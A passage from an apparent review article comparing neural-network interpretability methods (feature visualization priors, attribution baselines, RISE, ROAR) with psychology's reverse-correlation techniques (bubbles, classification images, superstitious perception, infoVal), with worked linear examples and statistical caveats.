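For a linear unit, we can work out what MACO hides. Let r_k be the fixed magnitude of wave k and φ_k its phase, and let |w_k| and θ_k be the magnitude and phase of the unit's weights for that wave. Apart from a constant factor, the activation is

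Σ r_k |w_k| cos(φ_k − θ_k).

Each term is largest when φ_k equals θ_k, however large or small |w_k| is. The finished picture therefore has the phases of the weights and the magnitudes of an average photograph. Two units whose weights have the same phases will have the same picture, even if one relies mostly on coarse patterns and the other mostly on fine patterns. This calculation leaves out MACO's random crops and added noise, but neither can change the fixed magnitudes.

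The random crops and noise make the images look more natural but reduce how strongly they activate the chosen unit. When Fel and colleagues removed both, the unit's activation rose from 5.05 to 11.7, and the images moved further from real photographs of the category.

MACO may nevertheless be more useful to people. In an experiment with 174 participants, Fel and colleagues showed visualizations of a unit together with two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and asked which copy would activate the unit more. People who saw MACO images chose correctly more often than those who saw Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no visualization. The experiment tested only units in the networks' output layers, so the result may not hold for units in earlier layers.

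### VITAL and its reference photographs

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) imposes a stronger prior. It records how strongly each channel in several layers responds to 50 reference photographs at each position. It then changes a random image until the image's activations have the same distribution as those of the photographs.

The program compares the distributions by sorting the activations. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions in the new image are 5, 0 and 1, and its sorted activations for the photographs average 0, 2 and 4. The program matches the two sets by rank, so the targets for the three positions are 4, 0 and 2. It then changes the image to reduce the squared differences between the activations and their targets. The photographs therefore determine how many strong and weak activations there should be, but not where. This discourages the repeated eyes or stripes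 found in many other visualizations, because a photograph would rarely activate a channel so strongly in so many places.

The results are far easier to recognize. The table shows the main scores for ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The second column gives the percentage of images that ResNet50 assigned to the intended category. The third gives the percentage that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, labelled correctly.

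| Images | ResNet50 correct (%) | CLIP correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21.30 | 6.73 |
| MACO | 29.43 | 12.87 |
| DeepInversion | 100.00 | 29.90 |
| VITAL | 99.90 | 66.62 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.11 |

DeepInversion also uses statistics of the network's activations, but it maximizes the category score as well. VITAL scored 58.79 and MACO 360.74 on FID, which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs in a network's features (lower is better). Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that FID is aligned with VITAL's objective.

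They also ran two studies with people. In the first, 58 participants rated the pictures and described them in their own words, and VITAL's pictures did better than those of the other methods. In the second, 42 participants saw the same kind of covered photographs as in Fel and colleagues' experiment. For units inside the network, they answered correctly 95.24% of the time with VITAL, 88.89% with MACO and 87.30% with Fourier images. This result is more relevant because it concerns predictions of the unit's behaviour, but the study covered only nine such units. Fourier images gave no significant benefit over no images in Fel and colleagues' experiment, so much of the 87% may reflect people's ability to guess which part of a photograph matters.

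A high CLIP score shows that the picture contains the category, but not that the category's unit caused it to appear. For a category such as "tiger", the standard version of VITAL neither maximizes the unit's activation nor uses its weights. The unit affects the picture only through the choice of tiger photographs as references. If someone changed only that unit's weights, the optimization target would stay the same. Units inside the network have more influence, because VITAL picks the photograph patches that activate them most and gives more weight to earlier-layer activations that are relevant to the unit.

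Görgün and colleagues also applied this relevance weighting to category units. For "agaric", a type of mushroom, the weighted picture showed mainly the cap. They describe a trade-off between a picture of the whole mushroom, which people find easier to interpret, and one more faithful to how the network decides.

In one experiment, Görgün and colleagues varied the prior directly by adding photographs from outside the category to the references. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy on the resulting pictures fell from 66.62% to 47.30%, while ResNet50 still classified 99.93% of them correctly. Görgün and colleagues emphasize that the pictures remained much more stable than those of earlier methods. But the network had not changed, so the loss of recognizability came entirely from the reference photographs, and ResNet50's accuracy did not reflect it.

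### Noise levels and baselines in attribution maps

Attribution maps depend on similar choices. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of a photograph, and a different amount of noise can change which pixel looks most important. Consider a unit with the activation

f(x) = 3 sin(x₁) + x₂

and an image at (0, 0). If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average gradient is (3e^(−σ²/2), 1):

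| σ | Average gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 1) |
| 1 | (1.82, 1) |
| 2 | (0.41, 1) |

The first pixel has the larger effect for small changes, but for large changes its effect rises and falls and mostly averages out. Each of the three maps is correct for its own noise level. Smilkov and colleagues chose a level by eye, which favours maps that look clear, whether or not they describe changes of the size a user cares about.

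Other attribution methods compare the photograph with a *baseline*, an image that stands for the absence of any content. Integrated gradients, a popular method of this kind, gives pixel i the attribution

(x_i − b_i) × average of ∂f/∂x_i along the straight line from b to x,

where b is the baseline. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(b). The baseline matters even for a linear unit. For the one with the weights (3, 1, −2) and the image (0, 1, 1), the attributions are:

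| Baseline | Attributions |
|---|---|
| black (0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, −2) |
| mid-grey (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (−1.5, 0.5, −1) |
| white (1, 1, 1) | (−3, 0, 0) |

The first pixel has the largest weight, but with a black baseline it receives no attribution because it is also black in the image. With a white baseline, it receives all of it. Each map shows how individual pixels contribute to the difference between the response to the image and the response to the baseline, so a map is incomplete without its baseline, just as a classification image is incomplete without the noise used to produce it.

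### The case for a prior and the case against

The best reason to use a prior is that training optimizes a network's responses only to images like those in the training set, and its responses to other images are a by-product. An unconstrained search can move away from the familiar images, and the maximum it finds may have nothing to do with how the unit responds to photographs.

This can be true even of a linear unit. Suppose the activation is x₁ + 5x₂, and that across photographs x₁ has a standard deviation of 1 and x₂ has one of 0.01. The image of length 1 that maximizes the activation is (0.20, 0.98), which is almost entirely x₂. But in photographs, variation in x₂ typically changes the activation by about 0.05, compared with 1 for x₁. A picture made with a prior that keeps x₂ small therefore shows more about how the unit responds to photographs.

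On the other hand, the strange textures partly reflect the network itself. Fel and colleagues connect them with its sensitivity to adversarial examples, images altered very slightly to make the network mislabel them. The textures are less common in networks trained to resist such changes, so a prior that removes them makes a vulnerable network look like a robust one. Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature the network relies on.

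The appropriate kind of picture depends on whether the researcher is asking about ordinary photographs or deliberate manipulation. Even with a suitable prior, the researcher must still work out which parts of the picture come from the unit rather than from the prior. Fel et al. and Görgün et al. both raise this objection to learned generators. It also applies to their own methods, though less strongly to MACO, which takes only the average magnitudes from photographs.

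### Varying the noise or the prior

Researchers in both fields can repeat the procedure with a different noise distribution or prior and report what stays the same. For example, a psychologist can use two base faces, and an interpretability researcher can make one picture with a smoothness penalty, one with fixed magnitudes and one with no prior.

For the linear unit with weights (3, 1, −2), activation maximization returned (0.80, 0.27, −0.53), (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0) under three different constraints. The first pixel is bright in all three images and the third is never bright, which matches the unit's positive first weight and negative third weight. The second pixel ranges from zero to maximum brightness, so a careful researcher would not draw conclusions about it. Comparing the images supports fewer conclusions than any one of them seems to, but those conclusions are more reliable.

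Comparing results under different priors is informative only if the priors would not introduce the same details. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) visualizes features of an image generator, using five random seeds for each. But it makes each starting image by strengthening the feature under study, so agreement among the five would be weak evidence. *MIMIC* (2025), which makes pictures of concepts in models that combine vision and language, replaced the statistics of real images in its prior with those of generated images and found no significant drop in quality. However, both sets of images showed the intended concept, so both could have introduced the same details. *Readout Representation* (2025) makes a sharper comparison by reconstructing images from a network's activations, first with the help of a generator and then by adjusting the pixels directly without one.

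When a detail appears under only one prior, the researcher can remove it from the image and measure the unit's activation again. If the activation falls sharply, the unit responds to that detail, and the other priors may have prevented it from appearing. If the activation barely changes, the detail probably came from the prior.

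## Do methods that hide parts of an image show what is normally used?

Researchers can hide most of an image instead of adding noise to all of it. They show an observer a few random fragments at a time and find which fragments are associated with correct answers. The resulting map shows which parts of the image are enough for the task, but an observer who sees the whole image may use fewer parts or different ones.

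### The bubbles method

Gosselin and Schyns introduced the best-known method of this kind, called *bubbles*, in 2001. The experimenter covers an image with a grey mask and opens soft-edged round holes, the bubbles, at random places. The observer then classifies whatever is visible. Let W_i be the visibility of pixel i on a given trial, from 0 (hidden) to 1 (fully visible). The *bubbles image* at that pixel is

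B_i = (sum of W_i over correct trials) / (sum of W_i over all trials).

Suppose a pixel is fully visible on 200 trials and hidden on the rest, and the observer answers correctly on 170 of the 200. The pixel's value is 170/200, or 0.85. If the observer is right on 75% of all trials, they do better than average when this pixel is visible, while a pixel with a value of 0.75 makes no difference.

In *Understanding Visual Categorization from the Use of Information*, Bonnar, Schyns and Gosselin (2001) tested 45 students on photographs of ten faces, each with a neutral and a happy expression. One group identified the person, another judged the gender, and a third judged whether the face was expressive. The researchers split each photograph into six layers, from coarse to fine detail. They left the coarsest layer visible as a background and revealed parts of the other five through bubbles placed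 separately in each layer.

They also adjusted the number of bubbles to keep performance at 75% correct. People needed 33 bubbles on average for identity, 20 for gender and 15 for expression. In the finest layer, the useful regions were the eyes, mouth and chin for identity, the eye on the left of the picture for gender, and the mouth for expression.

### RISE and occlusion maps

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, applied nearly the same calculation to image networks, without citing the work on bubbles. Their method multiplies a photograph x by thousands of random masks and records the network's score f for a chosen label each time. The importance of pixel i is

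S_i = Σ_t f(x ⊙ M_t) M_t,i / (N · E[M_i]).

Here M_t is the mask on run t, N is the number of masks, E[M_i] is the pixel's expected visibility, and ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel.

Two substitutions turn the formula for bubbles into this one. The first replaces the 1 or 0 for a correct or incorrect answer with the graded score f, usually a probability. This makes each run more informative, because scores of 0.9 and 0.6 count differently even if the network would choose the same label both times. The second replaces the pixel's actual total visibility with its expected total, which matters little after thousands of runs.

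With all-or-nothing masks, each pixel's value in a bubbles image is the proportion of correct answers when that pixel is visible. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes the RISE value for a pixel as the mean prediction when that pixel is included.

RISE doesn't need a correct answer, so it can map the evidence for a mistaken label. In one photograph of sheep, a ResNet50 network also detected a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" highlighted the black sheep. A RISE map is made for a single photograph, whereas a bubbles image usually combines trials with many pictures.

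To make a mask, Petsiuk and colleagues start with a 7 by 7 grid and make each cell visible with probability ½. They enlarge the grid smoothly to cover the 224 by 224 pixel photograph and shift it randomly. They used 8,000 masks per photograph for ResNet50. The coarse grid reduces the number of possible patterns from 2^50,176 to 2^49, but each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels, so the map can't show much detail finer than that.

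To make an *occlusion map*, the researcher hides only one patch of the photograph at a time and records how far the score falls at each position. In their comparison, Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-by-64-pixel patch and moved it 8 pixels at a time.

### What the maps recover from a linear observer

Murray and Gold worked out what a bubbles image shows for a linear observer with template T who has to tell signal X from signal Y. Its expected value is

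E[B] = u + v · b ∗ b ∗ (T ⊙ (X − Y)),

where b is the shape of a bubble, ∗ means blurring, and u and v are constants.

The difference between the signals appears because the mask multiplies the signal. On a trial with X, the observer's weighted sum is Σ T_i X_i W_i, so the observer in effect weights the mask by T ⊙ X. Masks that raise this sum favor correct answers to X, and masks that lower the corresponding sum for Y favor correct answers to Y. Adding the two kinds of correct trial therefore gives T ⊙ (X − Y).

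The first blur occurs because each bubble reveals a whole neighbourhood of pixels, so the observer's answer depends on all of them. The second occurs because the experimenter adds up whole bubbles, not just their centres. The derivation assumes an unbiased observer and a template in which no single pixel has much influence.

The bubbles image is therefore blank wherever the signals are the same, however much weight the observer gives those places. For example, a linear observer's bubbles image would have missed the weights on the left-hand line in Ahumada's vernier experiment. A researcher can calculate the bubbles image from the classification image, but not the other way round.

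Gosselin and Schyns proposed that a bubbles image shows the overlap between the information an observer represents and the information available in the stimulus. The formula confirms this for linear observers. But a nonlinear observer might do better in the vernier task when the left-hand line is visible, because it helps them locate the other line. Murray and Gold point out that the left-hand line would then appear in the bubbles image even though it contains no information about the answer by itself.

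RISE has a similar blind spot. If we mask each pixel of a linear unit's input independently and leave it visible with probability p, the expected map is

S_i = p Σ_j w_j x_j + (1 − p) w_i x_i.

For the unit with the weights (3, 1, −2), the image (0, 1, 1) and p = ½, this gives (−0.5, 0, −1.5). Subtracting the −0.5 common to all three pixels leaves (0, 0.5, −1). As in integrated gradients with a black baseline, the first pixel gets no importance because it is already black. RISE's smooth masks also blur the products w_i x_i twice, as in a bubbles image.

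### Fat and thin squares

A more serious problem is that hiding most of an image may change how people process it. Murray and Gold tested this with *Kanizsa squares*, which consist of four discs, each with a quarter cut out. When the cut-outs face inwards, people see the edges of a square running across the empty gaps between the discs. Turning the discs slightly makes the square look fat or thin.

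Gold, Murray and colleagues had already measured classification images for this task in *Deriving behavioural receptive fields for visually completed contours* (2000). Three people judged whether squares shown in white noise were fat or thin, with 10,000 trials per condition. Their answers were influenced by noise along one or both vertical sides of the square, including in the empty gaps, where the fat and thin figures did not differ. An ideal observer would have used only the edges of the discs.

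In another condition, all the discs faced the same way, so nobody saw a square. With these fragmented figures, the three people relied almost entirely on the top-left disc. According to Murray and Gold, five more people in a later experiment also each used a single disc.

Murray and Gold then showed similar figures to three new people through about 30 bubbles. Each person completed two or three sessions of 1,200 to 1,500 trials, and the number of bubbles varied to keep performance near 71% correct. All three used two or three discs when the figures were fragmented. When only small pieces were visible, they apparently used whichever disc appeared. The resulting bubbles images suggest that people normally combine several discs, but the classification images contradict this.

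The bubbles images for the illusory squares were necessarily blank in the gaps, because a bubble there reveals only the grey background, which can't help anyone answer. One of the three people used only a single disc, whereas everyone in the noise experiments used at least one whole side.

The noise and bubbles experiments tested different people, but the difference in results is unlikely to be due to chance. None of the eight people in the noise experiments used more than one disc of the fragmented figure, while all three in the bubbles experiment did. If we divided these 11 people at random into groups of eight and three, we would get this split once in 165 times. The discs were also turned further in the bubbles experiment (10 degrees, compared with 1.75), but Murray and Gold report that the original results held for turns of up to 8 degrees.

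### Gosselin and Schyns's defence

Gosselin and Schyns had anticipated part of this criticism. In a 2001 control experiment, they showed people whole faces, faces reduced to the regions that bubbles had marked as helpful, and faces reduced to the other regions. People recognized faces from the helpful regions about as well as they recognized whole faces, and much less well from the other regions.

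Murray and Gold consider the matching performance on reduced and whole faces inconclusive. Gosselin and Schyns gave all the pictures the same total contrast, so the helpful regions had more contrast when shown alone than as part of a whole face. Performance could also match if a face contains several equally informative features and people normally use only one or two. Bubbles would lead them to use different features on different trials, and the reduced face would contain all of them.

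Gosselin and Schyns replied in *No troubles with bubbles*, defending the method on several grounds. Murray and Gold (2004) describe and answer these arguments in *Reply to Gosselin and Schyns*. The first argument was that a linear observer is too simple a model to set standards for research on how people categorize what they see. Murray and Gold agree that the model is incomplete but consider it a useful first approximation. Their analysis of bubbles was the only rigorous one at the time.

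Gosselin and Schyns also argued that bubbles can recover the whole template in all the interesting cases. With bubbles of one pixel there is no blur, so the experimenter can divide the bubbles image by the difference between the signals. This works only where the signals differ, and where the difference is small, the division greatly magnifies the random error. If the bubbles image has an error of 0.01 at every pixel, then, up to a common factor, the estimated weight has an error of 0.01 where the signals differ by 1 and an error of 0.5 where they differ by 0.02. Murray and Gold add that people often use places where the signals don't differ at all, such as the gaps in the Kanizsa squares.

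The rest of the defence concerned people's strategies:

- People often see partly covered objects in everyday life, so looking through bubbles isn't entirely unnatural. Murray and Gold reply that ordinary objects usually hide large, continuous parts of one another. We rarely identify a face through 25 small holes.
- In a face-recognition experiment, bubbles and classification images suggested roughly similar strategies. Murray and Gold object that the classification image was miscalculated, because an observer who has to recognize many faces may have a separate template for each.
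- In another experiment, the contrast energy people needed fell in a straight line as the number of bubbles increased, which Gosselin and Schyns took as a sign of a constant strategy. Murray and Gold find this plausible but unproven. The experiment also used 400 to 700 tiny bubbles, which leave something visible in every large region, while earlier experiments had used about 25 larger ones.

Murray and Gold mainly answer that finding the same strategy in one task doesn't refute evidence that it changes in another. The reply apparently didn't explain why the Kanizsa result should be discounted, so that result is still evidence that bubbles can change a strategy. It's unclear how often they do, especially with faces. People who are better at recognizing whole faces also tend to need fewer bubbles, which suggests that both tasks depend on some of the same abilities, though people could still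 use different regions of the face in each.

The two sides nearly agreed on a remedy. Gosselin and Schyns accepted that bubbles could be too large, and Murray and Gold suggested multiplying each pixel by Gaussian noise with a mean of 1 and a small standard deviation, such as 0.1. This keeps the whole image visible, and for a linear observer the result contains the same information as a bubbles image. By Stein's lemma, applying this noise to a network would give the averaged gradient multiplied by the image.

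### Masked images are unfamiliar to a network

A network with fixed weights can't switch strategies as a person can, but it may process a masked photograph very differently from a whole one because it wasn't trained on images with parts greyed out. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masks can add false evidence. For example, if a mask leaves an oval region visible, the network may label it a balloon.

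Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar images can reduce a network's accuracy. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

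The original network lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, but the retrained networks were only 13 points below normal, so most of the loss came from the unfamiliar images. The remaining pixels contained enough information for most of the original accuracy. A block of 8 by 8 pixels still has about six visible pixels on average, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are usually similar. RISE hides about half of a photograph in smooth patches. This is a much milder change, so its maps are probably less distorted than one might expect from these figures.

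This problem also affects a common test of attribution maps. In the *deletion test*, the researcher hides pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and measures how quickly the network's score falls. Petsiuk and colleagues report a score of 0.108 for RISE and 0.142 for occlusion on ResNet50, where lower is better. But a map can do well by giving the highest ranks to the pixels whose removal most disrupts the network's output. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the aim of deletion as fooling the classifier as quickly as possible, and they chose constant grey over blur partly because blurring small regions had little effect.

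### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to address the problem that removing pixels makes images unfamiliar to the network. For each attribution method, they removed the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained five new networks on the altered images and measured their accuracy. A good ranking should produce a large drop in accuracy. Gradient maps and two other popular methods did no better than a random ranking, although all three had seemed to work when the network wasn't retrained.

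Retraining changes the question, however. It shows whether the remaining pixels are enough for a new network, which may use them differently from the original. An artificial example in the same paper illustrates the difference. Each data point has 16 inputs,

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

and the model has to report whether z is positive. Only the first four entries of a are nonzero, so 12 inputs contain no information about z. The disturbance η affects all 16 inputs, in proportions given by d, and ε is independent noise.

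Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative inputs first. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it stayed the same until they began removing the informative inputs. They conclude that retraining evaluates the ranking correctly, because a ranking that puts uninformative inputs first is wrong.

That conclusion is right about the data but not about the original model. The model can use the uninformative inputs to cancel η, so they are suppressors, like the second channel in Haufe and colleagues' brain-recording example. Removing them leaves some of η uncancelled, which is a real reason for the original model to fail. After retraining, the new model can cancel η using only the four informative inputs. ROAR therefore gives no credit to a map that correctly shows how the original model uses suppressors.

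ROAR also favours blurry maps. In tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that for three attribution methods, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. The paper suggests that two of the best-scoring methods benefited from their smooth maps. Smoothing the maps from another method, InputIBA, raised its score to match theirs.

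Song, Cha and Seo (2023) tested this more systematically in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*. They altered finished attribution maps without using the network or the data, so the changes couldn't add information about the network, but the ROAR scores often improved. Blurrier maps consistently scored better on three image collections, and also in ROAD, a variant of the test. This is probably because a blurry map removes whole regions, while a finely speckled map leaves neighbouring pixels that a retrained network can use to infer the missing ones. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that one map describes the network better than another.

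### When several cues are enough

Even if a network handled masked images perfectly, redundant cues would still be a problem, as they were with the Kanizsa discs. Consider two units that respond to a dog's ears and nose, with an output of either 0 or 1. The first responds if either feature is visible, and the second only if both are. RISE shows each feature independently with probability ½:

| Unit | Fall in output when one feature is hidden | RISE value for each feature | RISE value for an irrelevant region |
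|---|---|---|---|
| either feature is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.75 |
| both features are necessary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

For the first unit, an occlusion map with a patch that covers one feature at a time is blank, which wrongly suggests that neither feature matters. RISE marks both features as important, but in both units' maps each feature scores 0.25 higher than the irrelevant region. The two RISE maps look identical after researchers rescale them for display, as they usually do.

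ROAR can miss redundant cues, as occlusion can. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all of a set of redundant inputs are removed, so they remove pixels in several stages.

A researcher can tell the two units apart by testing all four combinations: both features visible, only the ears, only the nose, and neither. This is easy to do with a network, and it shows which features are sufficient and which are necessary. It doesn't show which feature determines the output when both are visible and either would be enough.

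To find that out, the researcher has to make the cues disagree. In the fragmented figure, this would mean turning one disc as in the fat version and the others as in the thin version. Added noise has a similar but smaller effect because it can make a visible disc look turned the other way, whereas a mask can only hide the disc. Two networks could therefore give identical outputs for every masked version of a dog photograph but different outputs for a photograph that combines a dog's ears with a cat's nose.

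## Can a convincing picture appear when there is nothing to find?

"Nothing to find" can mean that the stimulus contains no signal, or that the observer has no template. Reverse correlation can work without a signal, as long as the stimuli vary randomly and the observer's answers depend on that variation. Without a template, averaging still produces a picture, but the researcher has to be able to tell that it is noise.

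### Letters and faces in pure noise

Gosselin and Schyns tried reverse correlation without a signal in *Superstitious Perceptions Reveal Properties of Internal Representations* (2003). They showed people white noise and asked them to look for the letter S or, in a second experiment, for a smile on a face. The observers firmly believed they saw the letter or the smile. The researchers used the noise and the answers to compute images that they describe as the memory representations behind the perceptions.

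In *Internal surface representations approximated by reverse correlation*, Gosselin, Bacon and Mamassian (2004) later ran a similar experiment with stereograms, pairs of random-dot images that can give an impression of depth. Two observers each judged whether a large plus sign stood out in relief. They reported it in about half of 20,000 stereograms, none of which contained it.

The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *The Hidden Face Within*, describes a 2012 experiment by Smith, Gosselin and Schyns in which five people each judged more than 10,000 random black-and-white grids. The researchers told the participants that half the grids hid a face, and the participants reported seeing a face in 44% of them. For each person, the average "face" grid minus the average "no face" grid gave an image. It showed a fairly clear face for two people, a less coherent one for two more, and not really a face for the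 fifth.

The linear theory predicts that a convincing picture can appear even when the display never contains a signal. A person with a template for a dark S will answer "yes" more often when the noise happens to be darker along the curve of an S. A post on cogsci.nl explains that if people pressed keys at random, the average "yes" image and the average "no" image would approach the same uniform grey, and the difference between them would be blank. In practice the difference would be faint random speckle, because the number of trials is finite.

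A face or letter that emerges from pure noise can be good evidence that something in the observer made a "yes" more likely for some noise fields than for others, so it is not in itself a false positive. But the researcher still has to show that the pattern is more than random speckle and that it reflects what the observer is said to have in memory.

### Instructions and strategies

How often people report a target is weak evidence of what they saw. In *Faces in the mist*, Rieth, Lee and colleagues (2011) recruited 699 students to look for faces or letters. Training began with real targets, which were made harder to see and then removed without warning. After that, the students still reported targets on 32% of trials in the first face experiment and 36% in the letter experiment. But the researchers had told them to report a target about half the time and had said that people who feel they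 are guessing can be quite accurate.

Salge, Pollmann and Reeder (2020), in *Anomalous visual experience is linked to perceptual uncertainty and visual imagery vividness*, tested the effect of such instructions by telling 42 people that a face would appear on about half the trials, and another 37 to report a face only if they thought they had seen one. The second group seemed to report fewer faces, but the evidence was weak, since the data were only 1.7 times as probable if the instructions had an effect as if they had none. The link between vivid mental imagery and reports of faces was also weaker in the second group, which Salge and colleagues take as a sign that suggestion had at least some influence.

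A bias towards "yes" doesn't change the shape of a linear observer's recovered template, but guessing makes it fainter. If half of the observer's answers are guesses, with the same proportion of "yes" as the rest, the expected difference image is half as strong, and it takes four times as many trials to recover the template equally clearly.

An observer's strategy can affect whether their reports follow the noise. Laflamme and Enns (2019), in *Superstitious Perception*, asked people to look for a target in white noise either actively or by passively letting an impression come to them. In the passive condition, people reported the target more often when the noise contained more evidence for it. The active condition showed no such correlation. People can therefore report many targets without their answers following the noise.

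The instructions may also create the template that the experiment recovers. Someone told to look for an S can imagine an S and compare each noise field with it. A picture of an S then shows that the person followed the instructions, but not that they use the same S when reading. Details that the instructions didn't specify are more informative. According to Neuroskeptic, the 2012 experiment recovered a different face for each person. Chance would also make the pictures differ, so before calling the differences personal, a researcher should split each person's trials in half and check that the pictures from the two halves resemble each other more than they resemble another person's.

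In Rieth and colleagues' experiments, the classification image depended heavily on the details of the task. In the first experiment, the classification image for "face" was a scatter of dark patches, with more on the left. For letters, the dark patches were in the centre. When the researchers then drew an oval on every image, the classification image showed a pattern of eyes, nose and mouth.

The oval can't have produced this pattern directly, because it was the same on every trial and so couldn't correlate with the answers. It probably made people agree about where a face should be, which reduces the blending caused by uncertainty about position. It may also have encouraged people to look for a particular layout of features.

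All the students saw the same 480 noise images, so adding students reduces the randomness in the answers but not the chance peculiarities of the images. Even with unlimited students, the correlation between one pixel and the proportion of "yes" answers would have a standard error of about 1/√480, or 0.046. To control for this, Rieth and colleagues showed the images upside down to about half the students. This ruled out a lopsided set of images as the cause of the bias to the left, because the dark patches would then have moved to the other side when the images were turned.

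### How a filter can make noise look like a letter

People who look for a face in a noisy classification image are doing much the same task as the participants whose responses produced it. Neuroskeptic writes of the two less coherent faces that "you might be able to see it if you look hard enough", but people can also see faces in clouds that way.

Measuring the resemblance helps, but the result depends on how the researcher filters the image. If a classification image of 64 by 64 pixels is pure noise, its correlation with a picture of an S will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so a correlation of 0.2 would be overwhelming evidence of a match. But if the researcher first averages both pictures over blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, only 64 values remain. The standard deviation rises to about 0.125, and noise alone will produce a correlation of at least 0.2 about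 once in 18 attempts.

Filtering is still reasonable, because it strengthens a real match too, but researchers have to compare the filtered image with filtered noise. A researcher who tries five filters and keeps the most letter-like picture has up to a 23% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level, depending on how similar the filters are.

The simplest safeguard is a *permutation test*. The researcher shuffles the answers among the trials, which breaks any link between answers and noise, and repeats the whole analysis, including the choice of filter. After a thousand shuffles, the researcher knows how often that analysis finds an S when there is none.

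Researchers can also test each pixel, but with 4,096 pixels and a 5% level, about 205 would pass by chance. Dividing the level by the number of pixels solves this, and requires a pixel to be about 4.2 standard errors above zero. This is too strict for a smoothed image, where neighbouring pixels rise and fall together. Chauvin, Worsley and colleagues (2005), in *Accurate statistical tests for smooth classification images*, adapted a method from brain imaging that takes the smoothness into account. Let R be the area of the image divided by the square of the blur's width. Apart from a correction for the edges, the expected number of chance peaks higher than t standard errors is about

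0.176 × R × t × e^(−t²/2).

The researcher chooses the t that makes this number 0.05. For a 64 by 64 image with a blur 8 pixels wide, R is 64 and the threshold is about 3.7. The test can therefore detect weaker patterns than the pixel-by-pixel correction can, while keeping the chance of any false peak near 5%.

### When judges rate a few averaged faces

Social psychologists face a greater risk of false positives because they start with a base face, so even random choices produce a face. They usually have new participants, called judges, rate the averaged faces instead of testing the pixels.

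In the Dutch study of Moroccan faces described earlier, the researchers also measured participants' prejudice and made separate average faces for the low, moderate and high groups. Judges rated how criminal and trustworthy each face looked, and they rated the faces from more prejudiced groups more negatively.

*Type I Error Is Inflated in the Two-Phase Reverse Correlation Procedure* (Cone et al., 2020) criticized this design for producing too many false positives, or Type I errors. *Introducing the brief reverse correlation* (Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt, 2024) attributes the problem to an analysis that ignores how much the individual participants' images vary. Two averaged faces will always differ somewhat by chance. If one has slightly lower eyebrows, most judges may agree that it looks less friendly. Their agreement shows a real difference between the two pictures, but not between the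 groups of people who produced them.

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Suppose two groups have identical templates, and m judges each rate both averaged faces. Let s be the standard deviation of the rating difference from one judge to another. Let t be the standard deviation of the average difference that we would see if we repeated the first phase many times with new participants. A test that considers only the variation between judges expects its result to have a variance of 1, but the actual variance is

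1 + m t²/s².

If t is half of s, the usual 5% test gives these false-positive rates:

| Judges | False positives |
|---|---|
| 12 | 33% |
| 60 | 62% |
| 252 | 81% |

Recruiting more judges makes the problem worse because they measure a chance difference more precisely. More participants in the first phase would normally help by making the averages less noisy, but amplifying them for display can undo this benefit if the answers contain no signal.

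According to Schmitz and colleagues, Cone and colleagues estimated that about 66% of past research might have inflated false-positive rates. The conclusions of research exposed to this problem may still be correct. Schmitz and colleagues think replication failures are very likely, but as of 2024 they knew of no reported cases.

Researchers can address this problem by having judges rate each participant's own classification image, and by treating both the judges and the participants as random samples. But individual images are much noisier, and participants get bored and careless if researchers ask them for many more choices. Some researchers compromise by averaging the images within small subgroups.

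Schmitz and colleagues instead propose showing 12 or 20 noisy faces at a time rather than two, because a larger set is more likely to contain a face that resembles what the participant has in mind. In their second experiment, they matched the new and traditional methods for number of trials, time or number of faces shown, and independent judges found that the new method produced better images.

### Comparing an image with random answers

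Brinkman and colleagues introduced a measure called *infoVal* in 2019 to test whether an individual image contains more than noise. It uses the length of the classification image, ‖C‖, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. A consistent participant keeps choosing noise with the same features, so those features survive the averaging and the image is longer than one from random choices. A computer simulates many participants who choose at random and calculates

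infoVal = (‖C‖ − M) / (1.4826 × D).

M is the median length of the simulated images, and D is the median distance of the simulated lengths from M. If the lengths follow a bell curve, multiplying D by 1.4826 estimates their standard deviation, so a researcher can read infoVal as a number of standard deviations. The usual threshold is 1.96.

Schmitz, Rougier and Yzerbyt (2019), in *Comment on "Quantifying the informational value of classification images"*, found that the original program didn't follow this formula. It added up absolute pixel values instead of squared ones, which made little difference. It also left out the factor 1.4826, which made every score about 48% too high. They repeated one of the original simulations, with 1,000 runs for each level of random responding. The table shows how many images passed the threshold of 1.96.

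| Share of random answers | Passed, original program | Passed, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 62.5% | 97.0% | 87.8% |
| 75% | 55.3% | 30.2% |
| 87.5% | 12.5% | 3.2% |
| 100% | 4.1% | 0.6% |

The corrected measure rarely detects a signal when there is only noise, but it also fails to detect the signal from most participants who answer at random on three-quarters of trials. A low score is therefore weaker evidence that a signal is absent than a high score is that one is present.

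A high score shows only that the choices weren't random. Someone who gets tired of judging trustworthiness and always picks the face with darker eyes will still get a high score. *Improving reverse correlation analysis of faces* draws on 12 studies to offer further checks, such as looking for participants who probably didn't follow the instructions and for pairs of faces that differ too little to be informative. These checks can remove careless answers, but not the answers of someone who consistently judges something other than what was asked.

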